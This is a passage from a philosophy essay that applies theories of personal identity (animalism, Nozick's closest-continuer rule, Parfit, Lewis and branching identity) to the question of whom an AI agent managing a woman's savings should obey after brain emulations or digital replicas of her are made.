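4. The best description is therefore that both have become like Fawkes.
5. Charles matches Fawkes no better if Robert is unaffected, so the same description fits him when he is alone.

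The second emulation in case 3 corresponds to Robert. If two emulations would each be merely similar to Mara, rather than being her, then the same is true of a single emulation. Some philosophers reject step 5 because they think that whether someone is the original person can depend on whether a rival exists.

In a 1972 note to *Bodily continuity and personal identity*, Williams wrote that he had wanted to show that bodily continuity is necessary for personal identity, and in particular that similar memories and character cannot be sufficient. His argument supports the second claim much better than the first, because something other than a body might supply what is missing.

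Bodies might also split. Pomona College's *Physical and psychological fission* (1999), a set of teaching notes, considers a body divided into two halves that both keep working. Williams replied that anyone who traced the body's history would come across the split. By contrast, Charles's knowledge of Fawkes doesn't show whether Robert knows the same things. Similarly, an agent that finds a good match between an emulation and Mara's old letters can't tell from that match how many other emulations would match equally well.

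Pruss (2006) adds a puzzle about copying in *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, a draft whose arguments he does not find entirely convincing. A machine reads two brains, A and B, bit by bit, destroying them as it goes, and writes the result into a third brain. It copies the shared value where the two bits agree, and otherwise checks a switch to select A's bit or B's. If copying a mind kept a person alive, the switch's setting would determine which of the two survived.

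If the two brains are exactly alike, the machine never needs to check the switch, yet the switch would still determine who lived. Pruss finds that absurd. The organism and brain views avoid this puzzle because the machine destroys both brains, so neither person survives, however the switch is set.

### A brain transplant separates the two views

Suppose surgeons move Mara's cerebrum into the empty skull of another woman, Ines. They leave Mara's lower brain in place, so her body goes on breathing. The woman who wakes up has Ines's face and fingerprints, remembers Mara's life, and tells the agent to sell the fund's shares.

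On the organism view, she is Ines, with a transplanted organ and memories that are not hers. Olson writes that a detached cerebrum is no more an organism than a detached liver is. On this view, Mara is the unconscious patient across the room, so the agent should ignore the order to sell. It should instead take instructions from whoever may act for Mara while she is incapacitated, such as the holder of a durable power of attorney. On the brain view, Mara has woken up in a new body, and the agent should sell.

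Olson concedes that most Western-educated philosophy students can easily be led to say that a person goes with her cerebrum. But he also imagines surgeons putting the two halves of a cerebrum into two different heads. Both patients would remember the same life, but they could not both be the original person. The brain view therefore has its own fission problem, and it identifies a single principal only as long as the brain stays in one piece.

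Olson's argument could also support the brain view. There is a human head in Mara's chair as well as a human animal, and the head seems to be thinking too. If she is the only thinker there, the same three steps would prove that she is a head, or a brain. One reply, based on Peter van Inwagen's work, is that only living organisms are genuine composite objects, so heads and brains don't strictly exist. Olson accepts that this reply will persuade only people who already agree with van Inwagen, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

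Another problem arises between the two operations, when the cerebrum is in a dish and might still be thinking. If Mara is the animal left behind, the cerebrum cannot be her. It seems to be a new person, who began to exist when the surgeons removed it and will stop existing when they put it into Ines. Olson (2016) admits that this problem has "no really satisfying solution", but argues that animalism's main rival has it too. *Hylomorphism and Persons in Odd Situations* (2025) seeks a solution in Thomas Aquinas's account of persons.

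The brain view gives the more believable answer about the transplant and leaves the agent with a principal who can speak. However, none of the five cases involves a brain transplant, so the two views agree about all of them.

### What the agent should do in the five cases

The agent should obey the living human who gave the instruction, and anyone she or the law has authorised to act for her. It should not obey anything else that claims to be her, however closely it matches her. On the brain view, "the living human" means "whoever has her living brain".

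Neither theory of identity implies that authority over the agent stays with Mara until she or the law transfers it, so the rule needs this as a separate premise. Given that premise, an emulation could hold authority as her delegate or chosen successor, but not as Mara.

In case 1 Mara is alive, so she remains the sole principal and the emulation has no authority. In cases 2 and 3 the scan destroys her brain and her body dies. No emulation becomes the principal, whether there is one or two, because none of them is the woman who gave the instruction. The digital replica in case 5 is ruled out for the same reason, so the rule treats it the same as an emulation even though it is a much cruder likeness.

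Case 4 shows why the rule has to specify a *living* human. Some animalists, including Olson and van Inwagen, think an animal stops existing when its life processes end. Others, including David Mackie, think it lasts until its structure breaks down, which would mean Mara still exists for a time as a corpse. The agent needs a new principal on either view, because a corpse cannot give orders.

The rule does not identify the new principal after Mara's death, so the agent has to turn to estate law, which puts her personal representative in charge. The estate can use animalism to answer the emulation's lawyer. If Mara was an organism and that organism is dead, the executor's appointment stands.

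### Copies cannot dilute the original's authority

The rule is attractive mainly because it identifies one principal for as long as the original lives. Suppose a thief steals Mara's scan and starts 999 emulations. If each had an equal vote with her, she would hold one vote in a thousand over her own savings. Under the rule, she keeps all the authority, and the thief gains nothing by making more copies.

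It also protects her from scans she doesn't know about. Some philosophers say that a person survives through psychological continuity only if nobody else is continuous with her in the same way. Olson points out that, under this condition, if Martians secretly scanned his brain and ran the result, he would cease to exist in mid-sentence, and a new person with his body and false memories would finish the sentence. If this happened to Mara, her agent would lose its principal without any sign of a change. On the organism view, a harmless scan would not threaten her existence.

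### Replacing neurons one at a time

Suppose doctors replace Mara's neurons one by one with artificial parts that respond to signals exactly as the originals did. At a thousand neurons a second, replacing all 86 billion would take nearly three years. She stays awake throughout and sends the agent instructions every day. If she is still the principal at the end, a wholly artificial mind can be Mara. Otherwise, her authority lapsed at some step that neither she nor the agent noticed.

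Olson thinks no animal could be even partly inorganic, so an animal that receives a prosthetic leg becomes smaller and has something attached to it. If the same reasoning applies to Mara's artificial neurons, they never become part of her. Her heart and lungs keep working, so she still exists and formally keeps her authority. But a device that is not part of her now does the thinking, so it is doubtful whether the orders that come out of her mouth are hers.

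Defenders of the brain view can say that Mara dies when too little living tissue remains to count as a brain. Or they can apply Olson's own principle that a material thing may change all its parts gradually, and say that her brain has survived by becoming artificial. In that case, an artificial brain can be the original principal if its living parts were replaced gradually.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil seems to want that result. According to Mind Matters (2025), he doubts that a copy would be you but thinks you would survive gradual replacement. Mind Matters, which argues that people have souls, objects that both procedures preserve the same pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the difference.

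Keith Wiley and Randal Koene deny that gradually replacing a brain's neurons and destructively scanning it to start a copy differ in whether the person survives. As the blog Conscious Entities explains their argument, if slow replacement preserves a person, faster replacement should too, since no particular speed looks like the point where identity is lost. Replacing every neuron at once should then also preserve the person, and that is hardly different from destroying the brain in a scan and starting a copy. Conscious Entities suggests that interruption matters more than speed, since new neurons join a process that is already running, whereas a scan stops it. But the blog also notes that someone whose brain froze solid and later revived would surely be the same person, even though the process had stopped.

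A defender of the organism or brain view can accept that the boundary is vague, because a vague boundary still allows clear cases. Some men are bald, even though no single hair marks the point where a man becomes bald. The agent still needs a usable line, and the obvious one is the legal death of Mara's body. Until then she is the only claimant, so the agent doesn't have to decide how much of her is artificial.

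That line works less well if her body dies and the artificial brain keeps running in a machine. The agent would then have to treat the mind that gave it orders the day before as a stranger. Francescotti (2021) tries to avoid such results with a "hybrid" account, on which people can survive gradual replacement and also go with a transplanted brain. This fits common intuitions better, but an agent that followed it would have to consider how a brain became artificial as well as whether a human body was alive.

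### The emulation as a stranger

Under the rule, the emulation in case 2 has all of Mara's memories, but its orders have no more authority than those of someone who has read her diaries. Mara may have paid for the scan because she expected to wake up and go on living as the emulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that animalism implies a person has no self-interested reason to prefer this kind of transfer to annihilation. Many people would find that very hard to accept.

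Olson replies that memory misleads us here because it is normally such good evidence. In real life, whoever remembers your life from the inside is also the same animal as you, so we never have to choose between memory and the animal. He also asks what anyone could do to produce the original rather than a replica. Suppose one society wants to revive the philosopher Wittgenstein from a brain scan, and another wants only a replica to interview, to spare the man himself. Both would run the same file in the same way. If this brings back Wittgenstein himself, there is no difference between reviving him and making a replica, which Olson thinks cannot be right.

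Olson also offers a test of self-interest. In it, kidnappers will scan you harmlessly, start an emulation, and then torture either you or the emulation, and they let you choose which. Olson says a completely selfish person would choose to have the emulation tortured. He argues that if the emulation's suffering doesn't matter to you in the way your own does while you are alive, destroying your brain during the scan should not change that. He admits he is not very confident about this.

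These intuitions also vary with point of view. *Williams on the self and the future* (Ninan, 2021) discusses Williams's later claim that imagining a body swap from the inside supports bodily continuity, while imagining it from the outside supports psychological continuity. An AI agent would always judge from the outside, where the emulation's claim looks strongest.

Animalists can call an emulation a stranger without denying that it is a person. Olson allows that there could be people who are not animals. An emulation might deserve protection from deletion and fair pay for its advice about the archive, but still have no right to instruct Mara's agent.

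Another defence is to concede that the emulation's existence is valuable to Mara even though the emulation isn't her. According to *Animals, Persons and Bioethics*, Olson's animalism includes the claim that what matters in survival is the continuation of our psychology, even if it continues in someone else. But this claim is hard to reconcile with the kidnapping example, where the selfish choice favours the body over the copied mind. It also weakens the case for the rule, because if Mara's concern for the future properly follows her memories and plans, she has a good reason to want the agent to obey the emulation, even if it isn't her.

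## Authority goes to the single closest continuer

Many philosophers think Mara's body matters to her identity mainly because it normally carries her memories, plans and character. If something else carried them, Mara could be that thing. An emulation might then be the person who instructed the AI agent, rather than a stranger who seems to remember doing so. But a mind, unlike a body, may be easy to copy, so several continuers could qualify as Mara at once. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that the original person is whichever one continues her most closely, provided it is close enough and no other is equally close.

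### Overlapping chains of memory, intention and character

Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of direct psychological connections, such as memories, intentions that lead to later acts, and character traits that persist. The chain can link stages of a life that no single memory spans. At sixty, Mara may remember nothing about being six, but she remembers being forty, at forty she remembered being twenty, and at twenty she remembered her first school. Continuity requires enough connections between each day and the next. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, sets "enough" at half the number that hold over a day in nearly every actual person's life.

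The connections also need the right kind of cause. An actress who memorises Mara's diaries knows about Mara's past from reading about it, not from living it. Nozick gives a purer example in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), quoted in the blog post *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010). As you die, molecules elsewhere in the universe happen to form the exact configuration of your brain. The resulting person matches you perfectly but does not continue you, because nothing about you produced the match.

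Philosophers disagree about which causes are acceptable. A strict version of the theory accepts only the continued working of the same brain, which rules out every emulation. A looser version accepts any reliable process, including an accurate scan, so it gives emulations a claim to the agent.

### Why defenders add a no-branching condition

Two emulations can both be psychologically continuous with Mara, but they cannot both be Mara, so psychological continuity is not enough for personal identity. *Fission and Personal Identity Over Time* (Merricks, 1997) quotes Parfit's list of what might happen to someone who splits in two: he does not survive, he survives as one of the two, or he survives as both. Saying he survives as one seems arbitrary if both match him equally well, and saying he survives as both counts two people who could disagree with each other as a single person.

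Many defenders of psychological continuity therefore accept that he does not survive, and they build this into their definition. A later person is Mara if and only if:

1. that person is psychologically continuous with her, through the right kind of cause; and
2. nobody else existing at that time is.

The second clause, the no-branching condition, makes no difference in ordinary life. It also lets the definition match the brain view about transplants. Uzquiano's *What Matters in Survival* describes a similar case in which only one person continues the patient psychologically, so the patient survives with a new body.

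Few philosophers find the condition attractive in itself. In *Persons, Animals and Human Beings*, a chapter of his book *Personal Identity*, Noonan quotes Olson calling it a "startling claim". Olson says people accept it only because it seems the best solution to the problem of fission. The condition also gives the same bad answer in case 1 as in Olson's story of the Martian scan. Neither continuer would be Mara, so the agent would lose its principal. Nozick's rule can avoid this because a rival matters only if it is about as close as the closest continuer.

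### Nozick's rule as a procedure

Nozick meant his rule to cover anything that lasts through time, including ships and clubs. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) sets it out as a decision tree. An AI agent could apply it to Mara like this.

1. List her continuers. Their properties must grow out of hers, not merely resemble them.
2. Score each continuer for closeness to her.
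3. Discard any that score below a threshold. If none remain, Mara no longer exists.
4. If one remains, or if one leads the rest by a required margin, that one is Mara.
5. If the leaders are too close to separate, none of them is Mara.

Nozick is firm about the threshold and the result of a tie, but less sure how far ahead of its rivals the closest continuer must be. He raises this question with an example in which surgeons move half of someone's brain into a new body, the other half keeps working in the old one, and both patients have the original person's full psychology. The patient in the old body seems closer because he keeps more of the original body, but Nozick considers whether a winner must "decisively beat out the competition".

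Nozick also leaves the measure of closeness open, which affects the answer to the ship of Theseus puzzle. Workers replace a ship's planks one at a time, and someone later builds a second ship from the old ones. The repaired ship has an unbroken history, and the rebuilt one has the original planks. If those two properties have equal weight, the ships tie and neither is the original, although either would have been if the other did not exist. Nozick accepts that people might have to decide which ship to call the original, but he says we are not willing to let such a decision settle which future person is us.

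### Scoring Mara's continuers

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since Nozick gives none and nobody has measured how close an emulation is to a person. The scores compare each continuer with Mara on the day of the scan. The living Mara has forgotten a few things since then. The emulation has only just started running and has small copying errors. Some of Mara's friends accept it.

| Continuer | Memory (weight 0.4) | Personality (0.3) | Body (0.2) | Social ties (0.1) | Total |
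|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living original | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0.974 |
| Emulation | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.729 |
| Digital replica | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Each total is a weighted sum. For the emulation it is (0.4 × 0.97) + (0.3 × 0.97) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.729. The threshold is 0.6 and the required lead is 0.05.

The replica does badly on memory because it has only what Mara wrote down or recorded. Its personality is harder to score, since a good imitation of her style could mislead a judge. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained the language model GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Even experts struggled to tell the model's answers from Dennett's, and non-philosophers did no better than chance.

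A future replica that scored 0.7 for memory, 0.9 for personality and 0.6 for social ties would total 0.61 and pass the threshold. Its properties come from Mara through her messages, so the requirement that a continuer grow out of the original does not clearly exclude it. To exclude the replica, a defender of the rule would have to raise the threshold or argue that training on someone's messages is the wrong kind of cause.

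### The rule in the five cases

Like the rule based on the living body, Nozick's rule needs the extra premise that Mara keeps her authority until she or the law transfers it.

In case 1, Mara and the emulation both pass the threshold, but Mara leads by 0.245, so she is the sole principal. The margin is large enough that she doesn't need to worry about secret scans or stolen copies.

In case 2, the emulation's score of 0.729 passes the threshold. The only other candidate, Mara's corpse, scores about 0.2, nearly all of it for the body. The emulation is therefore Mara, and the agent should obey it. Estate law and the living-body rule both give the opposite answer. The brokerage firm would still take orders from the executor, so the emulation could control the agent but not sell any shares.

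Nozick's examples only partly support this result. He thinks a dying person might survive if a machine transferred their brain patterns to a blank brain in another body. But his machine uses an analogue process that removes the patterns from the old brain during the transfer. He suggests that this preserves more continuity, or at least seems to, than sending digital code, and an emulation would run on digital code.

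In case 3, each emulation scores 0.729, so they tie and neither is Mara. In case 4 there is only a corpse, and in case 5 the replica scores 0.30, far below the threshold. In all three cases, Mara no longer exists and her personal representative takes control of the agent.

### The choice of weights

Someone who believes only the mind matters would give the body no weight. If the other weights keep their proportions, they become 0.5 for memory, 0.375 for personality and 0.125 for social ties. The table below compares these weights with the original ones and with a set that gives the body 0.4.

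| Weight on the body | Living original | Emulation | Principal in case 1 | Principal in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9675 | 0.9113 | Mara, by about 0.056 | The emulation |
| 0.2 | 0.9740 | 0.7290 | Mara, by 0.245 | The emulation |
| 0.4 | 0.9805 | 0.5468 | Mara, with no qualifying rival | The personal representative |

If the body is given no weight, Mara's lead is barely above the required 0.05. If her memory score fell from 0.95 to 0.93, her lead would drop to about 0.046, and she and the emulation would tie. She would then lose authority over her own savings because she had forgotten a few more things.

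If social ties are left out as well, the emulation scores 0.970 and the living Mara 0.963, which is also a tie. So someone who thinks only psychological continuity matters gets the same bad answer to case 1 that the no-branching condition gave. Nozick's rule protects the living Mara mainly by giving weight to her body, which animalists already considered decisive.

Giving the body more weight changes case 2 instead. Once the body's weight passes about 0.34, the emulation falls below the threshold and the estate takes over. The facts about Mara and the emulation are the same in every row of the table, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the choice of weights.

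The threshold has a similar problem. Parfit imagines a series of operations that replace more and more of his cells and character traits with those of the film star Greta Garbo. Nozick says he would care equally about any closest continuer that is close enough to be him. Parfit replies that this concern would have to drop suddenly between two future people in the series who differ by only a few cells and one small trait. He calls this pattern irrational, but later withdraws the objection because such concern might be worth having if it is more satisfying.

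A sharp cutoff is less strange for authority over an agent than for concern about a continuer. The law sets a voting age even though nobody's judgement changes overnight, and an agent has to know whether an order to sell is valid. But an emulation that narrowly missed the cutoff with a score of 0.599 would have good reason to dispute every number used to exclude it.

### When a rival elsewhere changes who Mara is

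Under Nozick's theory, the emulation in case 2 is Mara. If a technician on another continent then starts a second emulation from the same file, neither is Mara, although nothing about the first has changed. Noonan rejects the theory for this reason. He defends the "Only x and y principle", under which whether an earlier and a later person are identical depends only on those two and the relation between them. Williams relied on the same idea when he argued that Charles matches Guy Fawkes no better if his brother has not changed in the same way.

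Nozick offers a counterexample based on the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria and Germany. He imagines that the group had twenty members and that three of them kept meeting in Istanbul. In 1943 the three hear that all the others are dead, and declare themselves the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine members had reached the United States and kept meeting there. The three happily admit that they were mistaken, and that the American group is the Vienna Circle and theirs is an offshoot. Whether the Istanbul group was the Vienna Circle therefore seems to depend on what happened in America.

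Noonan replies that the Istanbul group only claimed the title "Vienna Circle" and turned out not to be entitled to it. On Nozick's account, an extra group comes into existence in Istanbul if the Americans survive, even though nothing different happens in Istanbul. Noonan thinks it more natural to say that the same group exists there either way, and that the name belongs to whichever group has the best claim to it.

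Noonan's reply is persuasive about identity, but it makes the rule look better as a way of assigning authority. Titles and offices often depend on rivals. A woman can become her parents' eldest living child because her brother has died abroad, though she herself has not changed. "Principal" could work the same way. The agent would then obey the emulation because it is the best-placed successor to Mara's position, whether or not it is Mara. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, responds to the worry that Nozick has turned "person" into a merely practical notion. He argues that the theory is a metaphysical one, in which facts outside a person help determine who that person is.

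Either way, the agent may not know about the rival. Like the philosophers in Istanbul, it could act reasonably on what it knew and still be wrong. Under a rule like the notice rule in agency law, the first emulation's orders could stand until the agent had notice of the second. That would protect only the trades made before then. Someone who stole the file could still end the first emulation's authority by running another copy and making sure the agent heard about it.

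### Stored copies and rivals that die

Closeness depends on which earlier Mara the agent uses for comparison. Suppose she writes the instruction at fifty and has a harmless scan the same day, but nobody runs the file. By seventy she has forgotten a lot, changed many of her opinions and lost several friends. Compared with Mara at fifty, she might score 0.6 for memory, 0.6 for personality, 0.9 for the body and 0.5 for social ties, a total of 0.65. If someone now starts the stored copy and it scores 0.729, it leads by 0.079, and the agent would have to obey the copy instead of Mara, even though she is still alive.

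This happens under one of four methods Nozick considers for tracing an object through time, in which every later stage is whatever most closely continues the starting point. He notes that identity could then jump around considerably. Another method compares each stage only with the one just before it. Mara at seventy is by far the closest continuer of Mara the day before, because the copy lacks the last twenty years. An agent should use this method while she is alive.

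The step-by-step version makes it harder for the emulation to gain authority once Mara dies. In case 1, she might die three years after the scan, when the emulation has been living its own life since. The emulation does not closely continue the woman who has just died, so Mara's history ends and her estate takes over. A third version goes back to the most recent stage of Mara that anything now continues closely enough. If the emulation still resembles her as she was when scanned, it gains authority on the day she dies.

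Nozick's own intuition about who survives depends on how long the old and new bodies overlap. He imagines surgeons moving half of a dying patient's brain into a healthy body while the old body lingers. He thinks the patient can survive in the new body if the overlap lasts one minute, but that after three years the patient is the one in the old body and dies with it. It would be unfair, he writes, for someone "to be doomed by an echo of his former self". He doesn't say how long the overlap must last for the answer to change.

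For cases where the original and the copy overlap only briefly, Nozick also considers whether a person might exist before and after the overlap but not during it, like a watch that a repairer takes apart and reassembles. On this view, the emulation could order a reckless payment while Mara was dying, then deny responsibility after her death because it had not been Mara when it gave the order. Nozick thinks we could surely punish the later person for such a crime, but he admits that the view faces "a morass of difficulties".

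The age of a stored copy matters too. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI who dies in a parachuting accident and returns a week later from a backup five months old. The restored Shriya gets her possessions back, and perhaps she should keep a promise the old Shriya made after the backup. If the backup were five years old, perhaps she wouldn't have to. If it came from early childhood, losing the original would be much more like death. Schwitzgebel concludes that death and being the same person would become matters of degree. An agent could reflect this in its scores, but it would still have to decide whether to obey the restored Mara. If her backup predated the instruction, she might not know the agent existed.

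### What happens after a tie

Nozick accepts that a person with two equally close continuers ceases to exist, but denies that she should fear this as she fears death. Between them, the continuers might fulfil ambitions that she could not have combined in one life. It would be unreasonable for her to pay a lot of money to have one of them eliminated so that she could survive as the other. According to Nozick, people care about the best available realization of themselves, and after a tie each continuer is that. *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses* (Cooper 2008) defends this attitude as rational, using Nozick's image of "Platonic glasses", through which people see the world as an imperfect version of something finer.

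Noonan considers this no solution. Once the leaders tie, nothing is the original person on Nozick's own theory, so nothing can be the best realization of her either. Even if Noonan is wrong, Nozick's reply is about how Mara should feel before the scan. It doesn't tell the agent what to do in case 3, when one emulation says "sell" and the other says "hold". (Parfit draws a more radical conclusion from such cases, that identity is not what matters in survival.)

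Ties also give the emulations bad incentives. Mara may have no reason before the scan to eliminate either of them, but afterwards each could gain the whole fund by deleting the other. An emulation could also take the lead by contacting Mara's friends first. If this raised its score for social ties from 0.5 to 1, its total would rise to 0.779, exactly the required 0.05 ahead. The agent should therefore ignore any lead that a claimant has created after the split, though these leads may be hard to identify.

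In case 3 the estate can take control because Mara's body is dead. The gap is more serious in case 1 if the rule ignores the body and the result is a tie. The living Mara would no longer be the principal, and no court would open an estate for a woman who had not died, so nobody would have authority over the agent. Any workable version of the rule has to prevent that, either by giving the body enough weight to avoid the tie or by giving the living original priority when there is one.

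### Letting Mara choose the weights

Nozick writes, in a passage that Woike and colleagues quote, that "there is not simply one correct measure of closeness for persons". In his view, how a person chooses and weights the dimensions of closeness helps determine who she actually is later, not just who she thinks she is. Two people could therefore face the same scan and correctly give different answers about which continuer would be them.

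Cooper connects this with Nozick's view that a self partly creates itself. The self begins by becoming aware of itself, then adds, drops and reweights dimensions throughout its life. On this view Mara, unlike a ship, has some say in what makes her the same person.

An agent could therefore ask Mara for her weights before any scan and store the answer. Her own weights would be better than ones chosen by a software company, and they would give the emulation in case 2 a stronger argument, since Mara herself would have said that she could live on without her body.

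But Mara may not know her own weights. Woike and colleagues describe Nozick's weighting as an implicit process, and they also tested whether people's stated priorities match their choices. She might write down "memory and personality only" because it sounds enlightened, without realising that in the worked example she would then lose control of the agent while she was still alive. The agent should show her what her weights imply in concrete cases and ask whether she accepts the results.

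A further problem arises if people can change their weights throughout life. After a scan in case 1, Mara might decide that her body matters a great deal, while the emulation decides that bodies don't matter. The agent would need to know which of them was Mara before it knew whose weights to use. It can avoid this circularity only by keeping the last weights she gave before the scan, even though Nozick's theory allows the real Mara to revise them later.

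Some choices would also defeat the purpose of the measure. Woike and colleagues include possessions among their dimensions because some psychologists regard what people own as part of the self. If Mara gave possessions a high weight, whoever had already seized the fund would score better as a continuer and gain a stronger claim to control it. And if she could give all the weight to a feature that only her niece has, she would just be naming her successor. Cooper accepts some limits, since the shared concept of a person would not let anyone define herself as a number, but says they leave much leeway.

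Her stated weights are most useful when it is unclear which continuer she would have regarded as herself. They cannot bind her creditors, who never agreed to them. An agent could reasonably use them to decide whether to show her private letters to the emulation in case 2, if the executor allowed it. They would be a poor basis for letting the emulation spend money the law had already given to someone else.

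## Every copy inherits authority

If every copy inherits authority, the agent in case 3 answers to both emulations as co-principals. Under Nozick's rule, the tie leaves neither emulation in control of the agent, although either one would have controlled it alone. Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure in such cases. If one emulation is close enough to Mara to take over the agent, starting an equally good second one shouldn't disqualify it.

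Three theories of personal identity support the view that every copy inherits authority, but they disagree about who gave the agent its instruction. On Parfit's theory, Mara gave it, and nobody after the scan is Mara, though both emulations have what matters in survival. On David Lewis's theory, two people who shared a body until the scan gave it together. On the branching theory, one person gave it and then continued as both emulations.

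### What matters in survival can branch

Parfit uses "relation R" for psychological continuity and connectedness with the right kind of cause. Unlike identity, relation R can hold between one person and two later people. Parfit writes in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that when a person divides, the relation to each of the two resulting people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. Mara will be neither emulation, but that shouldn't trouble her, because her relation to each of them is as good as surviving.

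"Surviving as both" describes what Mara has reason to want, even if "survive" doesn't imply identity here. An obvious objection is that nobody can be two people, so the phrase either makes no sense or has nothing to do with identity. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, argued that the phrase can still be relevant without implying identity.

That claim is about concern, not authority. Mara may care about a child as much as herself without wanting the child to trade her shares. Parfit's argument gives her a reason to want the agent's work to benefit both emulations, but it doesn't establish that they may give the agent orders. A defender could add the premise that authority over the agent exists so that Mara can carry out her plans, and that whoever continues those plans in the way that matters should keep the means to do so. Someone who accepts this premise for the single emulation in case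 2 will find it hard to reject for the pair in case 3, since the first emulation's relation to Mara is the same whether or not a second is running.

Parfit also points out that relation R comes in degrees. A person has fewer direct connections to her distant future than to next week, and he thinks it cannot be irrational for her to care less about her distant future for this reason. If authority weakened in the same way, Mara would have less authority over the fund at seventy than she had at fifty, yet nobody thinks a customer's power over her bank account shrinks as her character changes. A rule for the agent could avoid this problem by using continuity alone. Connectedness has degrees, but Parfit defines continuity so that the chain of links either holds or doesn't.

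### Lewis's two people in one chair

Lewis agreed with Parfit that relation R is what matters, but he also wanted to keep the common-sense belief that identity is what matters. He reconciled the two by holding that there were already two people before the copying. On his theory, a person is a long series of stages joined by relation R, and each stage is a short-lived physical thing that walks, talks and thinks. Two people can share stages, as two highways can share a stretch of road. In case 3, one person consists of Mara's life up to the scan plus the first emulation, and the other consists of the same life plus the second. Nobody noticed that there were two because, in everyday counting, Lewis treats people who have shared every stage so far as one.

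This gives the emulations an unusually strong claim. Nothing has to pass to them from Mara, because each of them wrote the instruction.

It is unclear what "for me" meant when the user wrote it. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, considers two people who share a stage and, not expecting to split, think "let me survive". The shared stage does the thinking for both, so there is only one thought, and it cannot refer to a different person for each thinker. "Me" therefore fails to pick out either of them, as "the author" fails for a book with two authors. Lewis concludes that they must also have a plural wish, either weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive").

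He thinks the weak wish is the one that matters. If one of the two dies soon after the split and the other lives for many years, the strong wish has failed for both, since they share it, yet the one who lives on clearly has what people want when they want to survive. He also describes survival insurance, taken from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which a company records your mind from time to time and plays the latest recording into a blank brain if you have a fatal accident. He says that anyone who would be fairly well satisfied with this scheme mainly has the weak wish.

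Mara's instruction can likewise mean either "manage the fund for at least one of us" or "manage it for all of us". The weak reading would let the agent obey one emulation and ignore the other, so Lewis's theory alone does not make them co-principals. But his reason for preferring the weak reading doesn't apply well here. One person's survival takes nothing from another survivor, whereas giving the whole fund to one emulation leaves the other, who also wrote the instruction, with nothing. Two people who hire an accountant together expect the accountant to work for both. The strong reading is fairer here, though the argument for it is about fairness rather than the nature of persons.

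Parfit objected that, on Lewis's theory, the short-lived person does not survive as the longer-lived one. If an operator deletes the first emulation after a day and runs the second for years, the second is a different person who only used to share a body with the first. Parfit also objected that Lewis counts an ordinary woman as two people only because of something that will happen later. He compared this to claiming that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945.

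An agent would run into this second problem in practice. If someone starts a thousand emulations thirty years after Mara writes the instruction, a thousand people wrote it, and the agent could not have known that at the time. Before any split, it can use Lewis's everyday way of counting and treat Mara as one principal. After the split, it has to serve all the resulting principals, although nobody agreed to how many there would be.

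### One person with several instances

Mark Walker, Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley defend branching identity, the view that one person can continue as several. Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, rejects Lewis's shared stages and relies on the distinction between types and tokens. *Hamlet* is a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. Shakespeare's manuscript is long gone, but people still read the same play. If a person is like a play in this way, the two emulations are different tokens of one type, Mara. The proof that she cannot be identical with both then holds for tokens, but it doesn't rule out that both are the same person in the sense that branching theorists care about.

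Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, applies a similar idea to a scan that leaves the original person unharmed. Many people say that after such a scan you would still be looking out of your own eyes, so the upload would be somebody else. Wiley calls this circular because it already uses "you" to mean the person in the old body. Described neutrally, one person wakes in the old body and reports that the procedure failed, while another wakes in the new one and reports that it worked. He sees no reason to accept the first report and dismiss the second. He also argues that a person doesn't need a continuous viewpoint to stay the same person. A child who falls asleep in the car can wake up in bed, and a virtual reality headset can make someone feel that she is suddenly in another place or body.

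This is a good answer to the living original who says "I never moved", but it doesn't answer Olson, whose argument doesn't depend on what the scan feels like.

Branching theorists also disagree about case 1. Wiley compares the split to a cell dividing, which leaves two cells and no original. Walker has suggested that the person who keeps the old body has a stronger claim to be the original, because she is the same type and the same token as before. Wiley adds that the two minds are the same type only for a moment, until their experiences differ.

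A type also cannot give orders. An order to cut the gravedigger scene from *Hamlet* has to come from someone such as a director holding a copy, not from the play itself. If Mara the type is the agent's principal, the agent needs a rule about which tokens speak for her and what to do when they disagree. A company needs the same kind of rule because it can act only through people.

### Debts are easier to copy than orders

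Walker's main argument for branching is that any theory of identity that rules out fission is deeply problematic when a court has to decide whom to punish. In an earlier example of his, McCoy and Hatfield have invented a replicating machine together and want to kill each other. McCoy can kill Hatfield and then step into the machine, which destroys him and builds a replica. If the law identifies people with their bodies, the replica came into existence after the crime, so the court has nobody to punish and has to record a murder and a suicide. McCoy has every reason to go ahead if he believes that he survives as the replica.

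If a law accepts one replica as McCoy, but not two, he can still escape in almost the same way, by making a second replica.

A philosophical fable in *You & Yours* (Cushing, 2020) ends with a similar trick. An alien machine has turned a rich man, Horace Dent, into two men who both claim his money in court. One shoots the other in the car park, then jumps into the machine. The man who steps out says he is as innocent as a newborn and asks for two-thirds of the fortune.

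Walker's argument is persuasive about punishment. It also fits John Locke's view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, that people are accountable for actions they remember performing. Two replicas of a murderer both remember the murder, and a court can imprison both without shortening either sentence.

Debts are almost as easy to copy. If Mara owed her brother $20,000 when the scan took place, a court could hold both emulations jointly and severally liable. The brother could then pursue either emulation for the full sum but collect it only once, so he would lose nothing by having two debtors.

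Two people can each owe the whole of a debt, but they cannot each have final authority over the same fund, because one person's decision can block the other's. If the first emulation uses its authority to sell the fund's shares, the second can no longer choose to keep them.

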